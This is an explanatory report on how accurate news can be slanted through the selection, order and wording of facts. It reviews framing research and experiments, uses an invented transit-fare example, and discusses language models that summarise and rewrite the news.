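# How accurate news can shift readers' views: selection, order and wording when language models deliver the news

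## How can accurate news be slanted?

News slant is a consistent tendency to present a subject in a way that favours one side or interpretation. A report can be slanted even if every fact in it is correct. Reporters and editors nearly always know more than they can print, so they choose which facts to include, which to put first and how to word them. Those choices can give readers very different impressions of the same event. Communication researchers, psychologists and economists have studied slant for decades, mostly in newspapers and on television. Software can now slant the news too, since language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) summarise and rewrite it for many people.

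The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, compared how three outlets opened their stories about a battle American troops fought in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003. Fox News began with US forces killing at least 54 Iraqis and capturing eight while fending off ambushes. The New York Times began with American commanders, who vowed that the killing of "as many as 54 insurgents" would serve as a lesson, and with Iraqis who disputed the toll. Al Jazeera's English site also gave the figure of 54, but added that the commanders admitted they had no proof and that the only corpses at the local hospital were civilians.

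Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, later took the three openings apart. Only Fox mentioned the eight captives, only the Times the angry reaction of Iraqis, only Al Jazeera the bodies in the hospital. None of these facts contradicts another. To show that somebody had reported a falsehood, one would need something like a flat statement from Fox that the hospital held no dead civilians. (The case is a little less clean than that. Fox gave the death toll as a fact, while Al Jazeera attributed it to the military. If the army had miscounted, Fox's sentence would be wrong and Al Jazeera's would still be right.)

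Fact-checking catches little slant because fact-checkers test whether each sentence is true, and slant comes from which sentences are included and how they are arranged. A report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) argue in *Media Bias Detector* that accurate but biased coverage may do more total harm than invented news because far more people read it.

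Three kinds of choice produce the lean:

- **Selection** is the choice of which stories, facts, sources and quotations to include or leave out.
- **Order** is the sequence of what remains, including what goes in the headline and the first sentence.
- **Wording** is the choice of words, and of the form a number takes, for a fact that is already in.

Slanted news usually combines selection and wording. Harvard Magazine's *The Market for News* (2006) gives a made-up example in which unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession fears grow" and quotes an economist who laments the administration's failed policies. Another runs "Turnaround in sight", writes that the rate "inched up", and quotes an optimistic bank strategist. Choosing which expert to quote is selection, and writing "inched up" is wording.

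### A fare rise, told twice

The following example is invented, city and all. Suppose that these ten facts about Port Ellery are true:

1. On Tuesday the transit board voted 5 to 2 to raise the single fare from $2.00 to $2.30 on 1 March.
2. The fare last went up seven years ago.
3. Consumer prices in the city have risen 28 percent since then.
4. The transit agency has a yearly deficit of $24 million, and the higher fare will bring in about $9 million.
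5. The agency had planned to cut eleven evening routes if the board voted no. It will now keep them.
6. Riders on low incomes can go on paying $2.00 if they get a discount card.
7. Three in ten of the riders who qualify for the card have one.
8. At a public hearing, 41 of 52 speakers opposed the rise.
9. In an agency survey, 58 percent of riders accepted a higher fare if it kept the evening routes.
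10. The agency's director received a 6 percent pay rise in October.

Here is a favourable summary:

> Eleven evening routes in Port Ellery will keep running after the transit board approved a 30-cent fare adjustment on Tuesday. The fare, unchanged for seven years, will rise about half as much as consumer prices have in that time. Riders on low incomes can still pay $2.00 with a discount card. In an agency survey, 58 percent of riders accepted a higher fare to keep evening service. Most speakers at a public hearing opposed the change.

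And a hostile one:

> Port Ellery riders will pay 15 percent more from 1 March, after the transit board voted for a fare hike that 41 of 52 speakers at a public hearing opposed. The money will cover less than half of the agency's $24 million deficit. Seven in ten riders who qualify for a low-income discount card do not have one. The agency's director received a 6 percent pay rise in October. The agency had planned to cut eleven evening routes if the vote failed.

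A fact-checker with the list in hand would have to pass both.

| Matter | Favourable summary | Hostile summary | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year gap, consumer prices, rider survey | In | Out | Selection |
| Deficit, director's pay | Out | In | Selection |
| Discount card | What it offers | How few have it | Selection |
| Evening routes | First sentence | Last sentence | Order |
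| Public hearing | Last sentence | First sentence | Order |
| Size of the rise | "30-cent", "adjustment" | "15 percent", "hike" | Wording |
| Opposition at the hearing | "Most speakers" | "41 of 52 speakers" | Wording |

The last row is debatable. "Most" is a true but coarser version of "41 of 52", and Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone put coarse summaries in the same family as selection, since both pass on less than the writer knew. They call that family filtering, and they set it apart from outright distortion. (Hiding a fact that one could easily have reported counts, for them, as distortion. Port Ellery's summaries have about 75 words each, so something had to go.)

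Their formal definition of bias also helps explain how filtering can move a sensible reader. It treats an outlet's practice as a rule that turns the facts the outlet has gathered into a report. One rule is to the right of another if a reader who believes the outlet follows the second would, on average, shift to the right when it actually follows the first. The reader's mistake is about the rule. Somebody who takes the hostile summary for a fair sample of the facts will think worse of the fare rise than somebody who knows that its writer went looking for complaints. The definition only ranks one report against another and has no zero point, which is one reason neutrality is hard to define.

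### Framing

Researchers often call this framing, which means presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out and one interpretation becomes more likely. *Framing*, by the political scientist Entman (1993), gave what became a standard account. It says that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience. A writer can make a fact more salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

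The two Port Ellery summaries fit the scheme well. In the favourable one, the problem is the threat to evening buses and the remedy is the higher fare. In the hostile one, the problem is what riders must pay, and the mention of the director's pay rise invites a moral judgement that no sentence states. Entman considers what a frame leaves out just as important as what it includes. He writes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, news coverage offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions first with war likely later. Outlets reported the dispute between those two camps at length but rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

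Entman concluded that reporters can follow all the rules of journalistic objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because including scattered facts from the other side does not make a second interpretation equally easy to see. The favourable summary, for example, mentions the opposition at the hearing, but only at the end and in about seven vague words, and few readers would base their view on it.

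None of this requires bad intent. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, describe framing as a tool journalists need to fit a complicated issue into the space they have. A frame in a text also doesn't necessarily affect its readers. Entman warned that readers bring their own mental categories, and Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), reviewing research on framing through language, stress that people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

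In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, the political scientist Druckman (2001) divides framing experiments into two types. The first tests equivalence framing, which states logically identical information in different words, such as 5 percent unemployment or 95 percent employment. In the best-known test, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72 percent took the certain option. Other people chose between the same programmes described by deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and only 22 percent took the certain option.

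Emphasis framing means stressing one true consideration about a matter over another. For example, people's opinion of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about it as a question of free speech or of public safety. Most of the difference between the Port Ellery summaries is emphasis framing. Describing the same figure as "three in ten have one" or "seven in ten do not have one" would be equivalence framing.

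The effect of order is hard to classify as either equivalence or emphasis. Druckman discusses an old American survey question on whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to report the news as they see it. When the question was asked on its own, 36 percent said yes, compared with 73 percent when it followed a question about letting American reporters into a Communist country like Russia. Druckman thinks this is closer to emphasis because the earlier question brings a new consideration, fairness, to mind, although the identical wording makes it look like equivalence.

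In *The End of Framing as we Know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue that emphasis framing shouldn't be called framing, because it changes the content of a message as well as its presentation. They also object that Entman's definition is loose enough to cover almost any difference between two texts. If the hostile summary lowers support for the fare rise, an experimenter can't tell from that result alone whether readers responded to the presentation or learned something relevant about the deficit. This is a good objection. It doesn't make the effect on readers any smaller, but it does affect whether the effect is worrying, because a reader who changes their mind on learning of a $24 million deficit may be reasoning well.

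Two related effects, agenda-setting and priming, concern whole issues more than the treatment of one story. In agenda-setting, news coverage influences which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who made the idea famous with a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, held that readers infer an issue's importance from the amount of information in a story and from its position. In priming, coverage makes an idea salient, and people then use it as the basis for judgement (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016, *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*). A month of front-page stories about buses may persuade Port Ellery's residents that transit is the town's biggest problem (agenda-setting), and voters may then judge the mayor on the buses rather than the schools (priming).

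### Language models as news intermediaries

Search engines, social media feeds and news aggregators have stood between newsrooms and readers for years. Wang and colleagues describe recommendation algorithms as agenda-setters in their own right because they determine what readers see. The choice of articles can matter a good deal even within one outlet. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured the slant of individual articles that Americans consumed on Facebook. The gap in slant between what Republicans and Democrats read was 89 percent as large as the gap between an average New York Times article and an average Fox News one, and 53 percent larger than an estimate based on the outlets alone.

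Still, a reader who clicked on a link got the article as the newsroom wrote it. Language models now deliver news in several forms that break this arrangement:

- Chatbot answers: a user asks what happened, and the model composes a reply, often from several articles it has just retrieved.
- AI search summaries: a model-written answer appears on the search results page, alongside the links or above them.
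- Browser summaries: a built-in assistant condenses whatever page is open.
- Rewritten headlines: an app or a phone's notification system shortens or replaces the headline that an editor wrote.
- Newsroom tools: journalists use a model to draft headlines, bullet points or shorter versions of their own stories.

Earlier intermediaries chose which articles people saw. Language models can do that too, but they also rewrite the text, so the model, rather than the reporter, determines the selection, order and wording inside the story. A model can turn a balanced source article (the report it works from) into either of the Port Ellery summaries, or make a lopsided one more balanced. Editors who cut down agency copy have always had this power, but an editor makes one version for all the paper's readers, while a chatbot can make a new one for each request.

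### How experiments measure an effect

Comparing the readers of two newspapers reveals little about how the newspapers affected them, because people pick outlets that suit them. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a survey in which nearly 30 percent of conservatives, but under 15 percent of liberals, thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. Fox viewers with conservative opinions may well have held them before they started watching.

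A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Researchers recruit, say, 1,500 people and randomly assign each to read the favourable summary, the hostile one or neither. Groups of that size will have about the same mix of drivers and bus riders, and of left and right. If their answers about the fare rise then differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. The people who read neither summary are the control group. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether both summaries shifted their readers' views or only one did. To isolate the effect of order or wording, the researchers have to change only that feature.

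Careful teams also preregister their studies, which means they file a public, dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect data. A researcher who asks twenty questions and reports only the one that showed an effect can make almost anything seem to have an effect, and the plan makes that easy to spot.

Experimenters use different scales, so they often convert their results to Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical person sits from the average). Suppose readers of the favourable summary average 4.3 on a seven-point scale of support, readers of the hostile summary average 3.9, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then

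d = (4.3 − 3.9) / 1.6 = 0.25.

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that the average reader of the favourable summary is more supportive than about 60 percent of the people who read the hostile one. If one reader were drawn at random from each group, the reader of the favourable summary would be more supportive about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The difference between individuals is modest, but in an evenly split city the same shift would raise support from 50 percent to about 60.

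The value of d is usually larger when experimenters compare two texts slanted in opposite directions than when they compare one slanted text with a control group. If readers answer a minute after reading, d doesn't measure the effect over the following week.

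## How does the choice of facts change what readers believe?

Someone who reads only the hostile summary from Port Ellery sees six of the ten facts and no sign of the other four. To form a view of the fare rise, they have to guess what the full list is like from those six. People often reason this way, and it works when the part they see is a fair sample of the whole.

A crude score shows how far off a reader's guess about the full set of facts can be when the selection isn't representative. Each fact scores +1 if it supports the fare rise, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if it does neither or could go either way. The seven-year gap, the rise in consumer prices, the rescued evening routes, the discount card and the rider survey get +1. The low take-up of the card, the public hearing and the director's pay get −1. The vote and the deficit get 0. Another scorer might change one or two of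 these. All ten facts average +0.2, which is mildly favourable. The seven in the favourable summary average +0.57, and the six in the hostile one average −0.33.

How much should such a sample move a sensible person? Suppose a reader thinks the fare rise is either well founded, in which case 70 percent of the facts with a direction support it, or badly founded, in which case 30 percent do. The reader starts at fifty-fifty and then reads the favourable summary, with its five supporting facts and one opposing fact. If those were random draws, each supporting fact would multiply the odds by 7/3 and the opposing fact would divide them by 7/3:

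odds = (7/3)⁵ ÷ (7/3) = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

The reader ends up about 97 percent sure that the rise is well founded. Now suppose a second reader knows that this writer would have found five supporting facts and one opposing fact in either case. The summary is equally likely whether the rise is well or badly founded, so this reader's odds should stay at 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Both readers have the same six true facts, but they end up 47 percentage points apart because they have different beliefs about how the writer chose those facts.

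People mostly don't make enough of the correction that the second reader makes. In *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, the psychologists Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave people the background to a legal dispute, followed by the arguments of one side's lawyer or of both, and asked them to predict how a jury would decide. People who had heard one lawyer knew there was another and could work out from the background what the other would say, but they still leaned towards the side they had heard. They were also more confident than the people who had heard both sides, presumably because a one-sided story is more consistent.

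Even an explicit warning may not help much. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed people a video interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. Viewers formed matching opinions of prison guards in general, and telling them that this guard was highly unusual made little difference. Warnings about a source's politics do somewhat better. In the experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's own party cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28 percent.

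News readers are seldom warned about missing facts and don't know which ones the reporter left out. Omissions are harder to spot than loaded words because they leave no trace in the text. Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Media Bias Detector* that the distortion from neglecting whole subjects is also hard to notice, because neglected issues are by definition ones that nobody is paying attention to.

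### Same event, different facts

This is hard to test with real newspapers, because two newspapers that choose different facts also differ in wording, length and reputation. Researchers can avoid this problem by using language models to write many versions of one article that differ only in the features being studied.

Amir Tohidi and Samar Haider did this in a pilot study that Gardiner, Tohidi and Haider (2024) describe in *Investigating the Impact of Media Bias on News Readers*. They collected articles from different publishers about the US Federal Reserve's interest rate rise of March 2023. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 labelled every sentence as fact, opinion or quotation, and as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers then grouped sentences with similar meanings and kept the most informative ones from each group, so that no article would repeat the same fact in different words.

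The model wrote the test articles from this stock. It received 16 positive facts for positive selection and 16 negative ones for negative selection. The researchers separately varied what they called framing. A positively framed article used four positive quotes and opinions, and the model had instructions to write in a positive tone overall. Selection and framing could each be positive, neutral or negative, giving nine combinations. Tohidi and Haider tested seven, leaving out positive facts with negative framing and negative facts with positive framing because real newspapers rarely print such articles.

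Gardiner and colleagues randomly assigned people online to read one version of an article and then answer questions about its subject. A single article with a slight bias in selection or framing changed how people saw the rate rise, and negative articles had a stronger effect than positive ones. They report the direction of these effects but not their size, so the pilot doesn't show whether selection or framing matters more.

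Another problem is that Tohidi and Haider treat the choice of which quotes and opinions to print as framing, while this report treats it as selection. Their framing condition therefore mixes selection with wording. If positively framed articles move readers, the cause could be the positive tone or the positive comments from the four people quoted. The condition that varied only the facts is easier to interpret.

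The stronger effect of negative articles may not be general either. It fits many psychological studies in which bad news affected people more than good news, but the articles covered only one event, an interest rate rise. Borrowers tend to dislike rate rises, so a negative article may have been easier to believe than a positive one. Articles about a tax cut might have had a different effect.

### True facts against invented ones

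Most people would probably guess that lying to readers changes their views more than selecting true facts does, because a liar can invent whatever would be most damaging, while an honest but biased writer can only report what happened.

Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*. They again had language models write positive and negative articles. Some articles used only selected facts from mainstream news stories, some contained exaggerations, and others contained fabrications. The articles with fabrications had a large effect on readers' feelings and opinions, but no larger than the effect of those that used only selected facts.

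One possible reason invention doesn't help is that real events supply plenty of material. A reporter who wants to make a rate rise look terrible can find a family that has lost a house, and an imaginary family adds little to that. Another possible reason is that readers partly discount claims that sound too neat. The results in *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) fit this second explanation. Across four experiments, messages whose writers set out to be truthful persuaded more than messages whose writers set out to deceive, and people were more willing to share them.

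A newsroom or a piece of software can influence opinion as much as a competent liar can by choosing which facts to report, even when fact-checkers would find no errors in what it publishes.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The experiments so far measure an article's effect on a person who reads it. Its effect on a country also depends on how many people read it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated both for links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw during the rollout in early 2021.

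They worked in three steps. In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they showed participants headlines about vaccines and measured how much each headline changed their stated intention to get vaccinated. What mattered most was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was dangerous, and this held for true headlines as well as false ones. Next, they combined ratings by ordinary people with machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links, far more than they could test one at a time. Finally, they multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times people had seen it:

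total effect per user = sum over all links of (views × effect per view) ÷ number of users

Facebook's outside fact-checkers had flagged some of these links as misinformation. Per view, flagged links reduced people's intention to get vaccinated more than unflagged vaccine-sceptical links did, but the unflagged links had a larger total effect. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and unflagged links lowered them by 2.28 points. The study's headline figure, about 46 times, is the ratio of the two.

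This example uses invented numbers to show how a weaker message can have a much larger total effect. Suppose a flagged link lowers intentions by 1 point per view, but only one user in twenty sees such a link, so the average drop is 0.05 points per user. Suppose an unflagged link lowers intentions by only 0.3 points per view, but the average user sees 7.6 of them, so the average drop is 2.28 points. Each view of an unflagged link has less than a third of the effect, but people see these links 152 times as often.

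The best-known of these stories, published in the Chicago Tribune, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine and that federal health authorities were investigating. It drew about 55 million views on Facebook, over six times as many as all the flagged links combined.

The doctor did die, and the authorities did investigate, but someone who scrolled past the headline could infer the vaccine's risk only from a single case, of the kind that makes the news. To judge the risk, they would also need to know how many healthy people had been vaccinated by then and were fine, and how many healthy people die in any two-week period without a vaccine. In an exploratory analysis, Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the unflagged vaccine-sceptical content.

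That last number is less reliable than the comparison behind it. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do right after seeing a headline, not what they did in March. The sum also includes the full predicted effect of the tenth alarming headline, though it may well add less than it would on its own. Such overcounting would inflate the total for unflagged links in particular, since people saw so many of them. But even if the true total for unflagged links were a quarter of the estimate, it would still be eleven times the total for flagged ones.

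A more serious caveat is that some unflagged links were presumably false, because fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post. Gardiner and colleagues cite the study as evidence about factually accurate but misleading content, and much of the unflagged material does fit that description, including the Tribune's story. But the 46-fold figure compares links that fact-checkers had marked as false with links they hadn't, so it somewhat overstates the role of true stories.

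### A month of the other channel

People usually follow the same few outlets for years, and those outlets make similar choices every day about which facts to report. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the political scientists Broockman and Kalla (2025) tried to change what people regularly watched. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News and offered a random 40 percent of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week, through September 2020. They used quizzes about the programmes to check that people were watching. The remaining viewers carried on as usual.

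During that month, CNN spent much of its time on the pandemic and the government's failures in handling it, while Fox gave much more attention to violence at racial justice protests and to the idea that Democrats supported it. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, meaning that a channel reports the information that suits its side and leaves out the rest.

The viewers who switched learned what CNN had been covering. Compared with the control group, they were 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long COVID and 6 points more likely to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. Their attitudes also changed, with support for voting by mail 7 points higher. They were 11 points less likely to say that it was more important for the president to contain violent protesters than to deal with the coronavirus,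 and 13 points less likely to expect that many more police officers would be shot if Joe Biden won the election.

Those are sizeable shifts for people who were mostly committed Republicans with good reason to distrust CNN. The switchers also became more likely to agree that if Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would not discuss it, a result that bears more directly on the mechanism. Seeing what an outlet has left out is apparently more convincing than just knowing that it filters. But once the payments stopped, most of the switchers went back to Fox, and two months later the effects had largely disappeared.

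The design can't isolate the effect of selection, because CNN's presenters also use different words from Fox's, invite different guests and show different pictures. CNN makes partisan choices too, so its new viewers swapped one partial sample of the news for another, although regular Fox viewers still gained something because they had now seen both. But the results are what one would expect if selection caused much of the change, since the beliefs that changed concerned subjects that one channel had covered heavily and the other had not.

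Arendt, Forrai and Mestas (2022) also studied pandemic news in *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement*. They used a content analysis and a survey to establish how the media were covering COVID-19, then ran an experiment in which some people chose what to watch and others were assigned coverage. The coverage pushed opinion in its own direction only among people who had chosen it. Arendt and colleagues conclude that news mostly strengthens views people already lean towards.

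That is hard to accept as a general rule, because Broockman and Kalla's participants moved towards CNN's account of events even though they would never have chosen the channel without being paid. The amount of exposure may explain the difference. A short exposure adds almost nothing to what people have already heard about a pandemic that fills every bulletin, while a month of viewing can give them a lot of new information. If so, the selection of facts should change beliefs most on subjects readers know little about. A summary of an obscure transit vote could then mislead them more than a summary of another story about a president.

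### Choosing the subject

Outlets also set the agenda by choosing which subjects to cover, even when each article is accurate and neutral. Haider and colleagues cite research in which the amount of news coverage of crime and health risks was unrelated to the official rates, or even ran in the opposite direction. They also note that in the eight days before the 2016 presidential election, the New York Times ran ten front-page articles about Hillary Clinton's private email server.

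Readers can also misjudge how common something is by treating news stories as a fair sample of events. Someone who reads about five burglaries this week and one last week will tend to conclude that burglaries are up, but the outlet may have had more space for them because parliament had a slow week. More stories are weak evidence of more burglaries unless the outlet's rule for choosing which ones to print has stayed the same.

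It is hard to show that topic choice has any effect, because outlets tend to cover what people are already talking about. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, got round this by persuading newsrooms to let them randomise the timing of coverage. Over several years they recruited 48 American outlets, most of them small. For each run of the experiment, a few of these outlets agreed to write articles on one broad policy area, such as immigration or climate, and publish them at the same time. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no big news on the subject, randomly assigned the articles to one week, and used the other as the control.

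Over the week of publication, the number of Twitter posts about the policy area rose by roughly 13,000. This increase equals about 63 percent of a normal day's volume, or about 9 percent more discussion per day when spread over the week, which is a lot for a handful of minor outlets to add to a national conversation. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved about 2 percentage points towards the position the articles took.

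What people post can differ from what they believe, and people who post about politics are an unusual group. The experiment shows that when outlets coordinate their choice of topic, they change what people discuss in public but only slightly change the opinions people express. A single outlet would probably have had little effect. The researchers produced the effect by having several outlets cover the same subject in the same week.

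### Every report leaves something out

There is an obvious objection to all of this. Port Ellery's transit board must have produced hundreds of pages on the fare rise, and no reporter could print them. If omission is slant, then every report is slanted and the word stops being useful. *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets* grants the premise, noting that not all stories can or should appear, and puts the line at consistent avoidance of a topic, or consistent focus on one. That is roughly the right place for it, and the scores from Port Ellery allow a sharper version. For any summary,

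average of included facts − average of all facts = covariance of inclusion and score ÷ share of facts included

The covariance is positive if favourable facts are more likely to be included, negative if hostile facts are, and zero if a fact's direction is unrelated to its chance of inclusion. The right-hand side is 0.26 ÷ 0.7, or +0.37, for the favourable summary and −0.32 ÷ 0.6, or −0.53, for the hostile one. Length matters only through the share in the denominator, so a shorter summary can magnify a lean but has no effect if the covariance is zero.

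So it is quite possible to leave out a great deal without slant. Take the vote, the deficit, the evening routes, the discount card and the public hearing. That is half the list, and the five facts average exactly +0.2, the same as all ten. A reader who treats them as a fair sample will guess the overall direction correctly. (Real facts differ in importance, and a serious attempt would have to weight them. How to do that without smuggling in a view of one's own is a hard problem in measuring neutrality.)

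Giving both sides equal time would also skew the summary. With as many facts against the fare rise as for it, the summary would average 0, which is slightly more hostile to the rise than the full list warrants. Haider and colleagues treat such false equivalence as a bias in its own right, and one that is especially hard to detect because it looks like fairness.

A single short summary can be unrepresentative by chance, so the lean of a writer or an outlet only becomes clear over many stories. Haider and colleagues used language models to label over 140,000 articles that ten large publishers ran in 2024, and found that outlets' political coverage focused more on criticising the other side than on supporting their own. Limited space can't explain this pattern, because an outlet that was only short of space would leave out the other side's embarrassments about as often as its own side's.

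The covariance can also arise without a political motive. Editors everywhere prefer the unusual to the routine, so the Tribune needed no view on vaccines to print a story about a doctor's death. The same preference kept out the millions of people who had the injection and then went back to work, and every one of those cases was evidence that the vaccine was safe.

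## How do wording and order change views when the facts stay the same?

After choosing the facts for a story, an editor still has to choose the words and decide what comes first. One of the Port Ellery summaries called the fare rise a "30-cent" adjustment and the other called it a "15 percent" hike. Even if the summaries had been otherwise identical, their readers might have ended up with slightly different opinions of the transit board. The size of the difference depends on whether the words change only the tone or also tell the reader who did something, or how sure anyone is that it happened. In studies of real news language, the second kind of wording has most of the effect, though it can look like a matter of tone.

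### Two hundred saved or four hundred dead

The disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, comes close to a pure test of wording. People chose between programmes for 600 people, described by either lives saved or deaths. A large majority chose the certain option when the programmes were described by lives saved, but only a small minority did when the same programmes were described by deaths.

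Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life adds less to the total feeling than the one before. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 are dead, and "die" one at which all 600 are alive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Then

certain gain: √200 ≈ 14.1, gamble: ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

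certain loss: −√400 = −20, gamble: −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3

The certain option looks better in the first pair and the gamble looks better in the second, although the programmes haven't changed.

The effect replicates, but it is smaller than in the original study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated Tversky and Kahneman's problem with over 6,000 people in 36 groups and found an effect size (d) of about 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. That corresponds to a gap of very roughly 30 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with the 50 that Tversky and Kahneman found.

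Psychologists still disagree about whether readers take the two descriptions to mean the same thing. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200. On that reading, the first description means at least 200 survivors and the second means at least 400 deaths, so it is sensible to prefer the certain option only in the first case. When Mandel wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016), in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, explained the exact meaning to participants and still found an effect, so ambiguity probably explains some but not all of it.

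Readers can draw different conclusions from two logically equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, showed that people are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that it was full before. Similarly, "Seven in ten eligible riders do not have a discount card" suggests that the writer expected more of them to have one, and a reader who trusts the writer may reasonably conclude that the card scheme has gone badly.

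### A Klan rally on two channels

Most choices of wording in the news change the meaning at least slightly. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) compared two local television stations' reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report was about the Klan's right to speak and the other about the danger of disorder. They randomly assigned 222 students to watch one or the other. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies and make speeches, though the difference was less than one point on a seven-point scale.

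The two groups differed in how much importance they gave to public order. In a second experiment, which used a mock news website, the researchers also timed how quickly people recognised words connected with free speech and with order, and the frames made no difference. So people apparently already knew that rallies involve both speech and risk, and the report changed how much weight they gave to each.

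The reports covered the same rally but showed different scenes and interviewed different people, so the experiment varied the selection of facts as well as the wording. *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (Sniderman and Theriault, 2004) describes a simpler version, in which only the opening phrase of a survey question changed. When the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85 percent of people would let a hate group hold a rally, compared with 45 percent when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. This 40-point gap is very large for this kind of research, probably because respondents answered a few seconds after hearing the phrase and had nothing else to go on, whereas a television report contains much more.

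### One style rule at the Associated Press

Experiments like these don't show whether a change of wording matters when people meet it in their ordinary news, among thousands of other words. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories run in newspapers and broadcasts all over the United States, unintentionally created a test of this in April 2013, when it abruptly banned the term "illegal immigrant", which it had previously recommended. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the ban to measure how the term had affected opinion.

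A comparison of opinion before and after the ban would not be enough, because the Senate took up a major immigration bill that same spring and views might have shifted anyway. Nor would a comparison between places, which differ in countless ways. Djourelova combined the two. Some local newspapers had always printed a lot of AP copy and others very little, so the ban changed the language much more in some counties than in others:

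effect = change in AP-heavy counties − change in AP-light counties

Suppose, using invented numbers, that support for more border patrols fell from 56 to 53 percent in the AP-heavy counties and from 55 to 54 percent in the AP-light ones. The estimated effect would be −3 − (−1) = −2 points. The method assumes that, without the ban, opinion would have moved by the same amount in both kinds of county.

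Two checks make that assumption fairly believable. In the first, described in the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), Djourelova repeated the analysis using reliance on Reuters instead of the AP. The effect disappeared, and Reuters, a rival agency, had changed its language later and less abruptly. In the second, reported in Djourelova's *Online Appendix* (2023), the ban had no detectable effect on opinions about abortion, gay marriage, health care and other unrelated issues. If AP-heavy counties had simply been drifting left, some of those opinions should have moved too.

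The effect is small. In counties whose newspapers relied one standard deviation more on AP, support for increasing border security fell by 0.8 percentage points, about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Views shifted more among moderates and people in places with few immigrants. The ban had no measurable effect on how people voted. The 0.8 points is an average over everyone in a county, including the many who never read a local newspaper, so the effect on readers must be larger.

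AP's decision reached many outlets. Djourelova followed 2,385 of them and found that the term became rarer mostly because they were printing AP's text. Daily newspapers that relied on AP hardly changed their use of the term in their own articles, relative to other papers. Even the most conservative quarter of newspapers used the term less in the stories they took from AP. An earlier version of the study, *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language*, estimates that articles with the term fell by 28 percent in AP-reliant outlets relative to others.

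Readers would have had trouble noticing any of this. Among articles whose opening paragraph matched an AP dispatch almost word for word, at most about 60 percent credited the agency. The change in opinion may have spread beyond the newspapers' readers. *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (2026) reports that attitudes to immigration also softened in areas with many Facebook ties to the counties the ban had affected most.

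AP's writers mostly complied with the ban by leaving out any direct reference to legal status, so "illegal immigrants" became "immigrants". Readers lost a fact as well as a connotation. The volume of immigration coverage and its tone in other respects stayed the same, so the shift in public opinion could be due to either loss or both.

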